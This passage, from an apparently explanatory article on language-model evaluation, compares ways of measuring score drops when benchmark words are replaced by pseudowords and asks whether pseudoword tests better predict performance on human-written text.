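| Model B | 30% | 18% | 12 | 40% | 0.67 |

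The absolute drop, in points, is larger for model A. The relative drop, as a share of the original score, is larger for model B. Log odds are another option:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of correct answers. They give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, and on this measure model A lost more.

Each measure suits a different question. The drop in percentage points is the number of extra mistakes a user will see per hundred questions. The relative drop is the share of a model's correct answers that it loses without the familiar words, but it makes weak models look fragile. In the planning study by Corrêa and colleagues, random names reduced GPT-4.1 from 20 solved tasks to none, a drop of 100%, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 30 fewer tasks, a drop of only 13%. Log odds are useful for comparing models with very different starting scores, although they become infinite at 0%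 and 100%.

Whether people or models appear to lose more can depend on whether the drop is measured in points or as a share of the original score. On six respelled language puzzles, people lost 5.7 points and models lost 8, according to one of the published averages. As shares of the original scores, people lost 26% and models 18%. The trial therefore supports the claim that models depend more on familiar spelling only if points are the right measure.

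On a test with two options, where guessing scores about 50%, a fall of only five points from 60% to 55% removes half of the model's advantage over chance. Researchers should therefore publish both scores and the chance level to let readers calculate whichever measure they need.

Comparisons between large and small models need particular care. Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, asking for the same knowledge in an easier and a harder way, such as choosing between given answers or writing one. The harder way usually lowered scores, and in three of four tests the gap was significantly smaller for larger models. They did not test pseudowords, but if pseudowords make a task harder in a similar way, larger models will show smaller drops even when exposure inflates their original scores just as much.

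### Do pseudoword scores predict performance on natural text?

A tester might not care why a score fell, as long as the new score better predicts how models will do elsewhere. Sun and colleagues' study offers some evidence on this. It included COGS and SCAN, whose sentences come from computer programs, and GeoQuery and Spider, two sets of database questions that people wrote. The researchers compared how these tests ranked six models, again using Kendall's τ to measure correlation.

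Pairs of tests from the human-written sets had an average correlation of 0.54. When one test was human-written and the other came from a program, the average was 0.19. Scores on COGS or SCAN were therefore a poor guide to scores on human-written questions, even with the original words.

Replacing real words with pseudowords made almost no difference overall. The average correlation between the altered and unaltered tests went from 0.25 to 0.26. Some pairs changed more. The correlation between the TMCD version of GeoQuery, the harder of the two versions the researchers altered, and two versions of Spider rose from below 0.7 to about 0.8. But the correlation between the randomly divided version of GeoQuery and one of those versions of Spider fell from 0.84 to 0.73.

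With only six models, all small and old, these differences could easily be due to chance. The larger gap between 0.54 and 0.19 suggests that, for predicting performance on natural text, using sentences that people actually wrote matters more than replacing words like "hedgehog" with pseudowords.
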